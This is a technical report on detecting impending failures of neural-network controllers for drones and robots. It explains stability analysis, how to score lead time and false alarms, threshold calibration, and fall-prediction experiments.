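# Early-warning signals of failure in learned continuous controllers

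## Learned controllers and the places where a warning could arise

A learned continuous controller is a trained neural network that controls a physical machine by sending it commands many times a second. Such networks fly drones, balance walking robots and move robot arms. "Continuous" means that the commands can take any value in a range, such as 62% of a motor's full speed, whereas a chess program picks one move from a list. Engineers also call the network a policy, the general term for a rule that turns observations into commands.

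Machines run by learned controllers sometimes crash, fly away or grasp the wrong thing. Some researchers report that quantities inside the network, or in the commands it sends, change before the machine visibly leaves its normal course. If that holds up, a monitor could use these changes to switch to a backup controller or open a parachute in time. But a monitor that watches only position, tilt and speed can do that too and is simpler to build, so signals from the network or its commands are useful only if they come earlier or catch more failures. Testing whether they do requires first defining what counts as visibly leaving the normal course.

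### One trip round the loop

A network can be tiny if its only task is to keep a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, hovering at a fixed point. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained one with 2,084 parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network) and flew it on ten different real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms.

At every step, that network receives 22 numbers: the drone's position relative to the target, its orientation, its linear and angular velocity, and the four motor commands from the previous step. It outputs four new commands, one for each motor, which the motors take time to follow. In the training simulator, the time constant, roughly the time a rotor needs to get two thirds of the way to its new speed, was 0.03 to 0.1 seconds for speeding up and up to 0.3 seconds for slowing down. Thrust, gravity and wind then move the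 drone, the sensors measure its new state, and the next 22 numbers go in. In training, this loop ran 100 times per second of flight. The observation leaves out the actual speed of the rotors and the force of the wind, although both matter.

Eschmann and colleagues produced the network in two stages. They first used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts the network towards commands that led to higher rewards. This gave them 1,000 "teacher" networks, each specialized for one simulated quadrotor. They then used imitation learning, which adjusts a network until its commands match a teacher's, to train a single "student" to match all 1,000 teachers. The student had no input identifying which quadrotor it was flying.

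To do that, the student needs a memory, which it has in its hidden state, 16 numbers that carry over from each step to the next. These are latent variables, quantities inside a model that no sensor measures and to which no designer assigned a meaning. Eschmann and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple model that reads a network's activations, to estimate the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 numbers. On test data, the probe accounted for about 95% of the variation in that ratio. If a propeller loses thrust, some trace of the loss might therefore appear in the hidden state before the drone has sunk noticeably, but this is a guess. Each simulated quadrotor kept the same ratio throughout an episode, so the probe experiment does not establish that the estimate would track the change when a propeller breaks up in mid-air. Some support comes from a flight test in which the experimenters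 rested a tool on top of a flying drone and the network soon compensated for the extra weight.

Other drone policies have no memory. The one in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) has 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs, and it carries no hidden state from one step to the next. Its activations depend only on the current inputs, so they cannot contain any information about the drone that the inputs lack, though they may present it in a more usable form. In a network with memory, the hidden state also depends on a stretch of past observations and commands, but an outside monitor could record the same stretch. If internal signals have an advantage, it is probably that training has already taught the network to extract what matters, or that the signals contain information about the network itself, such as how widely its possible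 commands are spread.

### Four places to take a reading

The observable state is the drone's measured physical condition: position, attitude (its orientation in space), speed. This is what an ordinary safety monitor watches.

The next place is the command signal, meaning the controller's output or the measured response of the actuators, such as rotor speed. This signal can change while the position stays the same, because the controller compensates for problems. For example, a drone with a chipped propeller hovers as before, but the propeller has to spin faster to produce the same lift. Some ordinary monitors already use this signal. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, from the manual of an open-source autopilot, describes a check that compares the current each motor draws with the current its command should require, and flags a motor if the difference is too large for too long.

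Rotor speed is not strictly an internal signal, because the motor electronics report it whatever kind of controller sends the commands. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) took their warning from the rotor speeds of drones that flew on conventional controllers, with no neural network in the loop.

Strictly internal signals come from the network's activations, its latent variables, or the probability distribution over commands that some policies produce. Examples are the 16 hidden numbers above and a latent action, which is a command encoded as a vector in a learned space. *SALSA-RL* (Li and Maulik, 2026) computes a measure of local stability from how such a vector changes and links high values to risky behaviour and potential failure.

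The last place a warning could arise is a separate model that predicts the future, such as a world model, which is a network trained to predict what will follow from a planned action. A monitor can check whether the model predicts a crash, or whether its prediction disagrees with the later observation. These signals are internal to the controller only where the controller uses the model to choose commands.

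### Stability, first with one number

If the drone is 10 centimetres off its hover point and each step of the control loop multiplies the error by 0.8, the error falls to 8 centimetres, then 6.4, then 5.1, and is about 1 after ten steps. With a multiplier of 1.2, it grows to 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and is about 62 after ten steps. The error shrinks when the multiplier's absolute value is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. A multiplier of −0.8 therefore sends the drone to the other side of the target at every step, but the swings still die out.

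Stable loops differ in how fast they recover. A loop that multiplies an error by 0.8 at each step halves it in about three steps, while a loop with a factor of 0.98 takes about 34. This slower recovery near the border of instability is the basis of critical slowing down, a warning sign that ecologists and climate scientists used before drone researchers did.

A real drone has several errors at once, and they feed each other. Let one number stand for the error in tilt and another for the sideways drift, in suitable units, and let each step multiply the pair by the matrix

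$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new tilt error is 0.9 times the old tilt error plus 0.3 times the old drift, and the new drift is 0.9 times the old drift plus 0.3 times the old tilt error. Without the 0.3 terms, each error would shrink by a tenth per step. With them, if both errors start at 1, both are 1.2 after one step, while errors of 1 and −1 become 0.6 and −0.6. Along these two directions, the matrix just scales the errors, and the scaling factors, 1.2 and 0.6, are its eigenvalues. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, here 1.2. Because it exceeds 1, almost any small disturbance eventually grows.

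Weakening the link between tilt and drift from 0.3 to 0.05 changes the eigenvalues to 0.95 and 0.85, so every disturbance dies out. For a link of strength *c*, the eigenvalues are 0.9 + *c* and 0.9 − *c*, so the stability limit is *c* = 0.1. The stability margin is the amount of change or disturbance the loop can take before it becomes unstable. Here, the link can strengthen by 0.05 before reaching the limit if it starts at 0.05, but by only 0.01 if it starts at 0.09. In still air, an observer would see a steady hover in both cases.

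The matrix describes the drone, its motors and its controller together, so damage to a blade or a delay in a sensor can shift the eigenvalues even if the network's weights don't change. Eschmann and colleagues saw a similar effect in some of their drones, which bobbed slowly up and down. They could reproduce the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds.

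A drone's dynamics are nonlinear and change over time, so a matrix like this one is accurate only near one operating point and for small errors. The matrix that Li and Maulik compute describes how the encoded command changes from step to step, so a large spectral radius there does not by itself mean that the drone's motion is unstable.

### What counts as failure, and what counts as visible

This report covers failures of a finished network whose weights no longer change. Training runs can also collapse, but that is a failure of the process that produces a controller, not of a controller in operation. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) made a training run collapse with a single spike in the learning rate. They also found in retrospect that a learned summary of the training statistics had drifted before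 runs collapsed.

"Loss of control" of a drone needs a numerical definition. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) count control as lost in their simulations when the drone is more than 30 metres off its reference path, or rolls or pitches past 90°. By that definition, the RAPTOR drone lost control when an experimenter hit it hard from below and it tipped past 90°, but it dropped some height, righted itself and flew on. The 90° limit suits the controller used by van Beers and colleagues, because its design assumes smaller tilts, but it would be wrong for Eschmann's network.

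Limits taken from training also make poor warning thresholds. A RAPTOR training episode ended when the drone strayed more than 20 arm lengths from its target (about 80 centimetres for a drone with an 80-millimetre wheelbase) or exceeded 2 metres per second. In a later flight test, experimenters manually accelerated a quadrotor to 4.5 metres per second, then switched the network on, and the quadrotor recovered.

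Visible deviation is the first moment at which a stated monitor of the observable state raises an alarm. The monitor has to be stated because the timing depends on it. If the error from the earlier example, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, starts at 1 centimetre, a monitor with a limit of 5 centimetres raises the alarm at step 9, and one with a limit of 50 centimetres does so at step 22. An internal signal that jumps at step 15 is then six steps late against the strict monitor and seven steps early against the lax one. A researcher can therefore make an internal signal look good by comparing it with a lax monitor.

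A delay built into an alarm also leaves room for an earlier warning. The attitude check in PX4 compares the drone's tilt with the tilt commanded by the controller, and it reacts only when the difference has stayed above a set angle for a set time, one second by default. A warning issued half a second after the difference exceeded that angle would still come half a second before the alarm. The check does not run in the acrobatic flight mode, where flips are intended.

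The observer also matters because a monitor reads its estimate of the state, which can be wrong. In *Flight Termination triggered due to attitude failure*, a thread on the PX4 user forum, one participant describes a flight in which the software estimated a roll or pitch beyond the 60° limit, although the aircraft wasn't tilted that far, and the autopilot terminated the flight in the air. If that account is right, the "visible deviation" existed only in the estimate, but another participant blamed a failed motor.

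### Which failures could have a precursor

The best candidate for an early warning is a slow loss of stability margin. Van Beers, Kim and colleagues simulated a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and increased the force that topples the pole in steps. Doubling the force raised the average error in the pole's angle only slightly, from 0.0024 to 0.0028 radians. At two and a half times the original force, the pole stayed up, but the error was more than four times its original value, at about 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees), so a finely tuned monitor of the angle might also have detected the problem. At three times the original force, the pole fell in 98 of 100 runs.

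Real drones behave similarly. In flights by van Beers and colleagues with trimmed propellers, a drone with 10% blade damage followed nearly the same path as an undamaged one, although its rotor-speed signal had already shifted. At 15% it sometimes lost control in demanding manoeuvres, and near 30% it did so consistently. The eigenvalue reasoning applies to any closed loop, so a neural-network controller should show the same pattern, but all the controllers in these experiments were conventional.

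A sudden fault or collision generally gives no advance warning. When the tool struck the RAPTOR drone from below, none of the network's 22 inputs contained information about the coming blow, so its activations could not have revealed it. Van Beers and colleagues say that one cannot expect critical slowing down before an instantaneous fault. Two partial exceptions are a blade that cracks and vibrates for a while before it snaps, which makes the failure a slow one with an abrupt end, and a drone whose camera has the wall in view before impact, which may allow a predictive model to anticipate the collision. Otherwise, a monitor can at best detect the fault quickly. If it does so before the tilt crosses a chosen threshold, a paper could truthfully report a warning "before visible deviation", even though the warning came after the fault.

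Other policies control the robot well but still fail at the task. The clearest cases come from vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. In one *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) test, the salad dressing the robot was told to pick up was missing from the scene. The arm reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. Given the instruction "xxx", it moved almost as it did with the real instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the instruction named a new object, but the arm went for the old one in nearly all runs.

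*Heed* (November 2026) cites one explanation for why the problem persists when each training demonstration carries a single instruction: once the policy has committed to a task, reading the instruction no longer changes the error that training tries to reduce. To distinguish skill from obedience, *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) gives one score for grasping any object and another for ending up holding the object the arm was told to pick up.

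A stability measure can correctly stay at its normal value throughout such a failure, because the arm may still recover from a small push as well as before. Other monitors check for the failure directly. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presents Sentinel, which watches for erratic changes in a policy's distribution of actions and separately uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot keeps doing things that do not solve the task. The paper says that these two categories may not cover every failure, and that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) repeats both reservations.

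When an instruction has little effect on a robot arm's commands, the arm can be on the wrong course from the first command, but an onlooker notices only when the hand passes the right object. A monitor may be able to predict the failure earlier by testing whether changing the instruction changes the network's activations or planned commands. Signs of uncertainty seem less promising, since an instruction that hardly affects the network's commands may hardly affect its confidence either.

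## Lead time and false alarms: how a warning is scored

Lead time is the time from a warning, when the monitor under test raises its alarm, to a later event. Researchers choose different events. One is visible deviation, when a specified monitor of the observable state raises its own alarm. Another is the last recoverable moment, the latest time at which a particular response, such as switching to a backup controller, can still prevent the failure. A third is the failure itself, which also needs a definition, such as the first contact with the ground. In a fast fall, the last recoverable moment may pass before any deviation is visible.

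### Three lead times

The lead to failure is the time from the warning to the failure. The lead over the state monitor is the time from the warning to the visible deviation, and it is negative if the ordinary monitor was faster. The usable lead is the time from the warning to the last recoverable moment, minus the reaction time, which is how long the response needs to take effect. With *w* for the warning, *v* for visible deviation, *r* for the last recoverable moment, *f* for failure and ρ for the reaction time:

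$$L_{\text{failure}} = t_f - t_w \qquad L_{\text{monitor}} = t_v - t_w \qquad L_{\text{usable}} = t_r - t_w - \rho$$

Suppose a drone starts to oscillate, and a monitor of the network's activations raises an alarm at 2.00 seconds. A state monitor that tracks tilt raises its alarm at 2.30 seconds, and the drone hits the ground at 3.20. The activation monitor's lead to failure is 1.2 seconds, and its lead over the state monitor is 0.3 seconds. But a backup controller can catch the drone only if it takes over by 2.10 seconds, and it needs 0.25 seconds to take over. The usable lead is 2.10 − 2.00 − 0.25 = −0.15 seconds, so the backup controller takes over too late.

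The same warning could be useful with a different response. If the drone has a parachute that also takes 0.25 seconds to open and works until 2.80 seconds, the usable lead is 0.55 seconds. However, the tilt monitor would then also warn in time, with 0.25 seconds to spare. An early signal from inside the network is most useful when it leaves enough time to respond and the state monitor does not.

The last recoverable moment is hard to measure, because a single crash doesn't show what an earlier response would have achieved. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured it with a robot arm that carried a box on a flat plate at top speed, with only friction holding the box. When the box fell off, they replayed the motion with an emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the stop saved the box, they tried a later one, and if it didn't, they tried an earlier one, until they found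 a step where stopping worked but stopping one step later didn't. They did this in simulation and on a real arm.

Binary search assumes that once stopping has become useless, it stays useless. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) avoided that assumption in *RESCUE* by testing every checkpoint. They ran VLAs on simulated table-top tasks, saved the full state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, and restarted the failed runs several times from each saved point. They called a checkpoint recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it was at least one half. In 8 of the 20 failures they re-examined with more restarts, the chance of a rescue by a scripted manoeuvre did not decline steadily.

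The response strongly affected how many failures were recoverable. Of 66 failures of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 had a recoverable checkpoint if the policy simply carried on. That number rose to 33 if a script first made the arm pause, let go of what it held and draw back, and the median last recoverable checkpoint was then at step 64 of 220. In 32 of the failures, neither response worked from any checkpoint, so no warning could have helped.

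One of the monitors in that study counts how long the gripper has gone without moving more than a centimetre. On failed runs it raised its alarm at step 133 on average, which is 87 steps before the time limit but well after the typical last recoverable checkpoint. Every real monitor was late in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible, if the policy carried on. However, an alarm at a random time would also have been late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because rescue stops being possible so early.

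### The price of a long lead

A monitor that raises an alarm at step 0 of every run catches every failure with the longest possible lead time, but it is useless. Real detectors can come close to this. Shangguan and colleagues tested several existing detectors on their fast-moving box. In simulation, these detectors caught every failure (a recall of 1.0), but fewer than 40% of their alarms were real (a precision below 0.4). Their accuracy, the share of runs they classified correctly, equaled their precision. With perfect recall, that happens only if practically every successful run also sets off an alarm. One of the detectors raised its alarms after about 8% of the motion.

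A false alarm is a warning that no failure follows within a stated time. Even a low rate per step can produce too many false alarms to tolerate. A controller that runs at 50 hertz takes 3,000 steps a minute, so a 0.1% chance per step gives about three false alarms a minute. If the steps were independent, only about one minute in 20 would pass without any (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For one false alarm an hour, the chance per step would have to be about 1 in 180,000. In practice, neighbouring steps resemble each other and false alarms come in bursts, so ten alarmed steps may amount to one interruption. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per step, per separate alarm or per run.

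Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, measured how lead time trades against false alarms. They trained a small recurrent network to recognize when a Unitree G1 humanoid robot could no longer avoid falling. The network's inputs are the pelvis's tilt and rotation speed and the joints' angles and speeds. In the training data, they labelled the last stretch before impact as "falling" and tried stretches of different lengths. The third column below converts their results for a robot that runs at 50 hertz, on the assumption that false alarms are as common in ordinary use as in their tests.

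| Stretch labelled "falling" | Stable steps with a false alarm | Alarmed steps per minute | Lead to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 1.2 | 0.29 s |
| last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 1.8 | 0.41 s |
| last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 4.8 | 0.70 s |
| last third of the run | 4.1% | 123 | 1.22 s |

Meng and colleagues excluded an ambiguous middle part of each run from training in the first three rows, but not in the last. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds looks like a good tradeoff between lead time and false alarms. The longest lead, 1.22 seconds, comes with a false alarm on about one stable step in 24.

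To compare monitors' lead times fairly, researchers should first set all the monitors to the same false-alarm rate on the same kind of runs. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, did not do this when they compared their predictor with a SafeFall-style one on a simulated four-legged robot. On flat ground, their predictor warned 30 steps before failure on average, compared with 12 for the SafeFall-style one, but it also flagged 7.4% of safe episodes, compared with 1.6%. (Their table lists these as false negatives because they treat "safe" as the positive class.) They also computed the error rates from only the last five steps, so earlier false alarms don't count. The 18 extra steps may come partly from a better predictor and partly from a more sensitive setting, and the results don't separate the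 two.

Mean lead time leaves out missed failures, because a failure without a warning has no lead time to average. A monitor that warns of only the ten slowest of 100 falls, each two seconds ahead, has a longer mean lead time than one that warns of 95 of them 0.6 seconds ahead. A better measure is the share of all failures, including missed ones, that had a positive usable lead.

An average lead time can also mix very different cases. *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot* (Mungai and Grizzle, 2023) reports average leads of 0.46 seconds for sudden shoves and 0.91 seconds for slow pushes on a simulated two-legged robot, using one type of detector trained separately for each. A recovery manoeuvre that needs 0.65 seconds would fit within the mean of the two leads, but it would come too late for a typical shove. Single examples mislead even more. *Fall Prediction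 for Bipedal Robots* (Mungai, Prabhakaran and Grizzle, 2023) shows one simulated fall with 2.95 seconds of warning, while the average in its tests was 1.52 seconds.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked this out for a robot that stops and starts over at every alarm. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of those failures that the monitor catches, *S* the saving from stopping a doomed run early, and *R* the cost of interrupting a good one. The monitor breaks even at the false-alarm rate

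$$f^* = \frac{p \, d \, S}{(1-p)\, R}$$

For the monitor of gripper movement, *p* was 13.7% and *d* was 88%. Measured in resets, *S* was 0.09 and *R* was 1.24, so *f\** comes to about 1%. The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and the robot would have finished its tasks in less time without the monitor. Even a detector that recognized every failure at step 0 would have saved time only if its false-alarm rate was below about 3%. But this model counts only the time lost to a failure. If a failure breaks a drone, *S* is far larger, and many more false alarms are worth accepting.

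### Scores that need no threshold

Most monitors produce a continuous score, and the alarm threshold is a separate choice. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure case has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

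An alarm is less useful when failures are rare, because it is more likely to be false. The AUROC does not show this, since it does not depend on how common failures are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 flights fail, and a monitor catches 9 of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of the others. It raises about 50 false alarms and 9 real ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. If half of the flights failed, about 95% of its alarms would be real, but its AUROC would be the same.

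The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does reflect this. It summarizes precision over all levels of recall, and its chance level is the share of failure cases in the data, here 0.01. AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026), a probe on a VLA's activations reached an AUROC of 0.972 but an AUPRC of 0.352, and it still gave more than three separate warnings per episode with undisturbed images.

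A monitor may also have a high AUROC without giving early warning. All 262 failures in the RESCUE data hit the 220-step limit, whereas successful runs ended sooner. A monitor that only counted steps therefore separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The monitor of gripper movement scored 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restricted it to an early part of each task.

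### Setting the threshold from successful runs

With enough recorded failures, researchers can choose a threshold by trying several. Mungai and colleagues raised theirs from 0.5 to 0.9, and the false-positive rate fell from 27% to zero while the average lead time fell only from 1.79 to 1.66 seconds. But crashes are expensive to collect, and a new controller may fail in ways nobody has recorded, so many researchers set the threshold from successful runs alone.

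Conformal calibration is a way to do this with a guarantee. Take *n* successful runs, note the highest score that the monitor reached in each, and sort these maxima from low to high. To keep false alarms to at most a share α of successful runs, set the threshold at the maximum in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, that is the 95th. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its own maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. It does need enough runs, because with only 30 of them the smallest possible α is 1/31, or about 3%.

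The guarantee covers one successful run at a time. At 5% per run, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent runs is 64%. The guarantee also does not limit missed failures, since no failures were used in the calibration. The whole-run bound in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues) has the same limitation, although its thresholds can vary during a run.

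Calibrating on individual steps instead of whole runs weakens the guarantee because steps within a run are correlated. A minute of flight at 50 hertz gives 3,000 scores, but each is nearly the same as the one before, so ten such flights are closer to ten data points than to 30,000. A threshold that 1% of steps exceed also sets off an alarm on an average of 30 steps per minute. Calibrating on the maximum score from each run avoids both problems but leaves a much smaller sample.

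False-alarm rates are harder to control when conditions change. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation runs. On new runs, the rate for the monitor of gripper movement was about 7% for both VLAs. The rate for a monitor trained on one VLA's hidden activations, tested on tasks it had not seen, was 26.5%. These thresholds had no conformal guarantee, but such a guarantee would not have covered the new tasks either. A drone that moves from a laboratory to a windy field probably faces the same problem.

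### What counts as a failure, and what counts as new data

Moving the failure label changes every lead time measured to failure, even if the monitor stays the same. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of up to 0.9 seconds, measured to the moment when roll or pitch passes 90°, which comes before the crash. Meng and colleagues measure to the impact with the ground.

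Mungai and colleagues count the robot as fallen once its centre of mass is below 10% of its initial height. If the centre of mass starts about a metre up, it takes 0.43 seconds to drop that far even in free fall, so the robot is already going down for a good part of each lead time. In the earlier work of Mungai and Grizzle, a fall begins when any part other than the feet touches the ground, or when the feet leave it. The lead times in that work are shorter, but the robots also differ, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the definition.

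When a run fails by reaching a time limit, the lead time depends on an arbitrary end point. If the limit in the RESCUE tasks were 440 steps instead of 220, an alarm at step 133 on a hopeless run would have a lead of 307 steps instead of 87, but it would be no more useful. Human annotation also involves judgement. In simulation, Shangguan and colleagues automatically date the failure to the moment when the centre of the box drops below that of the plate. For the real arm, annotators mark when the box starts to fall off, which may be slightly earlier.

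The split between training and test data can also inflate results. Mungai and colleagues feed their classifier windows of ten consecutive samples, and neighbouring windows share most of their data. If windows from one fall were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could do well by recognizing that particular fall. All windows from an episode must therefore go into the same set. Even that may not be enough if the episodes are variations of a few tasks. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead of single episodes, the 95% interval for the extra resets due to the gripper monitor widened from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28.

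### Two fall-prediction experiments

Researchers have measured lead time most directly in fall prediction. The predictors are neural networks, but they take the robot's posture and movement as input, not its controller's activations. They are therefore good monitors of the observable state, and a signal from inside a controller would have to outperform them.

In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) tested such a predictor on Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 metres tall, as it stood still under a conventional controller. In simulation, they gave it 200 sudden or slow pushes in the back. On average, the predictor raised its alarm 0.42 seconds after a dangerous push began and 1.17 seconds before the fall, with no false alarms. At each alarm, a recovery controller took over, and it prevented 97% of the falls that would otherwise have happened. This is good evidence of a positive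 usable lead, but it does not show how early the alarm had to be, because the same recovery controller might also have coped with a later one.

Pushes from other directions were a harder test, since the training data contained only pushes in the back. The false-positive rate rose from zero to 8% overall, and to 13% for pushes from the side. Additional training on 400 pushes from the side brought the rate back to nearly zero. The average lead time for the wider range of pushes then fell from about 1.4 to 1.2 seconds, still far above the researchers' minimum of 0.2 seconds.

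On the physical robot, every alarm triggered the recovery controller, so nobody could observe which alarms were false or when the robot would have fallen. The 1.04-second lead time that Prabhakaran and colleagues report for these trials is the predictor's own estimate. Anyone who acts on warnings has this problem, because a successful rescue and a false alarm look the same afterwards.

In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied learned controllers performing a much faster motion, a front flip by a simulated Unitree G1. Their predictor uses recent observations to estimate whether the robot will get through the next 50 steps (one second) without anything but its feet touching the ground. They compared it with four SafeFall-style predictors, retrained on the same data and held to the same limit of 1% false alarms per episode. The SafeFall-style predictors caught between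 79% and 86% of the falls, with mean leads of 0.21 to 0.32 seconds, while the new predictor caught 92%, with a mean lead of 0.42 seconds. Some of this improvement may come from more thorough tuning, since they chose the new predictor's settings through a broad search but tried only four variants of the older type.

The same study also measured how much the warnings reduced falls and head contact with the ground. Without a monitor, the robot fell in 37.9% of flips under random disturbances. When every alarm handed control to a second network trained to land on its feet, it fell in only 7.4%, so most warnings came early enough for a landing. The remaining falls were harder on the robot, so the full system adds a third network that protects the head and hands when a landing looks unlikely. With it, the robot fell more often, in 26.1% of flips, but its head touched the ground in only 1.6%, compared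 with 5.0% with the landing network alone and 27.7% without a monitor.

The alarm also lowered the completion rate for flips from 62.1% to 59.6%. This suggests it interrupted about 4% of the flips that would have succeeded, even though the researchers had chosen the threshold to give false alarms in at most 1% of held-out stable episodes.

On a real humanoid robot, the LimX Oli, the predictor correctly classified 13 side flips, eight successful and five failed. Its mean lead time was 0.54 seconds, measured to the end of a matching simulation rather than to the real impact. It raised no false alarms in the eight successful flips, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level.

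## What eigenvalues at one moment leave out

A spectral radius above 1 means that disturbances grow, and one below 1 means that they die out, but only if the same matrix applies at every step. For a drone in a turn or a robot in mid-stride, the matrix changes slightly from step to step. Li and Maulik treat a high spectral radius in their matrix for encoded commands as a sign of a coming crash, but they can therefore offer it only as a local measure. Whether the radius is above or below 1 at one moment does not establish whether a crash is coming.

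### Matrices that change from step to step

Consider two matrices, each of which turns a pair of errors into the next pair:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

*M*₁ and *M*₂ both have a spectral radius of 0.5, so a loop that used only one of them would be stable. But errors can grow if the loop alternates between them. Starting with *M*₂ and errors of 1 and 0, the errors are 0.5 and 2 after one step, 4.25 and 1 after two, and 19.1 and 4.5 after four. The product *M*₁*M*₂ has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so the error along the corresponding eigenvector grows by that factor every two steps. A monitor that computed the spectral radius at each step would report 0.5 throughout.

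Eigenvalues at one moment can also falsely indicate instability. Suppose one matrix multiplies the first error by 1.2 and the second by 0.5, and another matrix does the reverse. Each has a spectral radius of 1.2, but alternating them multiplies both errors by 0.6 every two steps, so the disturbance dies out.

The joint spectral radius covers the worst case. For a set of matrices Σ, it is the fastest long-run growth per step that any order of multiplication can produce:

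$$\hat\rho(\Sigma) = \lim_{k \to \infty} \; \max_{M_{i} \in \Sigma} \; \lVert M_{i_k} \cdots M_{i_2} M_{i_1} \rVert^{1/k}$$

The double bars denote the norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. If the joint spectral radius is below 1, disturbances die out whatever order the matrices are applied in. For *M*₁ and *M*₂ it is 2.118, because neither matrix can lengthen a vector by more than that factor in one step, and alternating them achieves exactly that rate (2.118² ≈ 4.49 over two steps).

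Most sets of matrices have no such shortcut. Even two matrices can be ordered in about a billion ways over 30 steps. *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system* (2022) traces the joint spectral radius to Rota and Strang in the 1960s and restates the result that no algorithm can decide, for every set, whether this radius is at most 1. Algorithms can approximate it as closely as desired, but *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius* proves that none can do so in time polynomial in the matrix size and the precision unless P = NP, which would make a large class of hard search problems easy.

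The joint spectral radius is even harder to compute for a learned controller, because the controller's matrix varies continuously with the state, so the set of matrices is infinite. Li and Maulik call the calculation generally infeasible and examine single states instead. The joint spectral radius could also be too pessimistic for a robot, because it allows for sequences of matrices that the robot's motion never produces.

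### Growth before decay

Even a matrix that never changes can amplify a disturbance before removing it. If *M*₁ acts repeatedly on errors of 0 and 1, the first error jumps to 2, stays at 2 for another step, and then falls to 1.5 and 1. After ten steps it is about 0.04. The spectral radius of 0.5 describes the eventual decay but not the initial jump. On a real robot, that jump could drive a motor to its limit or take the robot outside the range in which the matrix is accurate, and the error might then never decay.

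Only a non-normal matrix can do this while its spectral radius is below 1. A real matrix is normal if multiplying it by its transpose gives the same result in either order. The symmetric matrix for tilt and drift in the first section is normal. Its eigenvectors are at right angles, so if its spectral radius is below 1, every disturbance gets shorter at every step. *M*₁ has only one eigenvector direction, and a disturbance in any other direction feeds into that one before fading.

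The Kreiss constant gives bounds on such temporary growth. For a matrix *M*, the standard definition is

$$\mathcal{K}(M) = \sup_{|z| > 1} \, (|z| - 1) \, \lVert (zI - M)^{-1} \rVert$$

where *z* ranges over the complex numbers outside the unit circle and *I* is the identity matrix. As Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, explains, the largest growth that powers of an *n* × *n* matrix ever produce lies between this constant and *e* × *n* times the constant (*e* ≈ 2.718). For *M*₁, the Kreiss constant is 1.25, so the worst disturbance must grow by a factor of at least 1.25 and at most about 6.8. The actual figure is 2.12. A normal matrix with a spectral radius of at most 1 has a Kreiss constant of 1, which means no growth.

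Mitchell also gives an equivalent definition, which compares how far an eigenvalue can move outside the unit circle with the size of the matrix change that moves it there. Non-normality therefore also affects the stability margin. Changing the zero in *M*₁ to 0.125 raises the spectral radius from 0.5 to 1. A diagonal matrix with 0.5 in both places has the same initial spectral radius, but raising it to 1 takes a change four times as large.

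Li and Maulik compute a Kreiss constant for their matrix of encoded commands, but their formula divides by the resolvent norm instead of multiplying by it. As printed, the formula gives infinity for every matrix, because the quotient grows without limit as |*z*| grows. Their plotted values are finite, so they presumably used either the standard formula or a limited range of *z* in their code.

They also apply the formula to a matrix *A* that describes the change in the encoded command, but the matrix that carries the command from one step to the next is *I* + *A*. For example, if the code is a single number and *A* is 0.5, *A* looks stable, but the number grows by half at every step.

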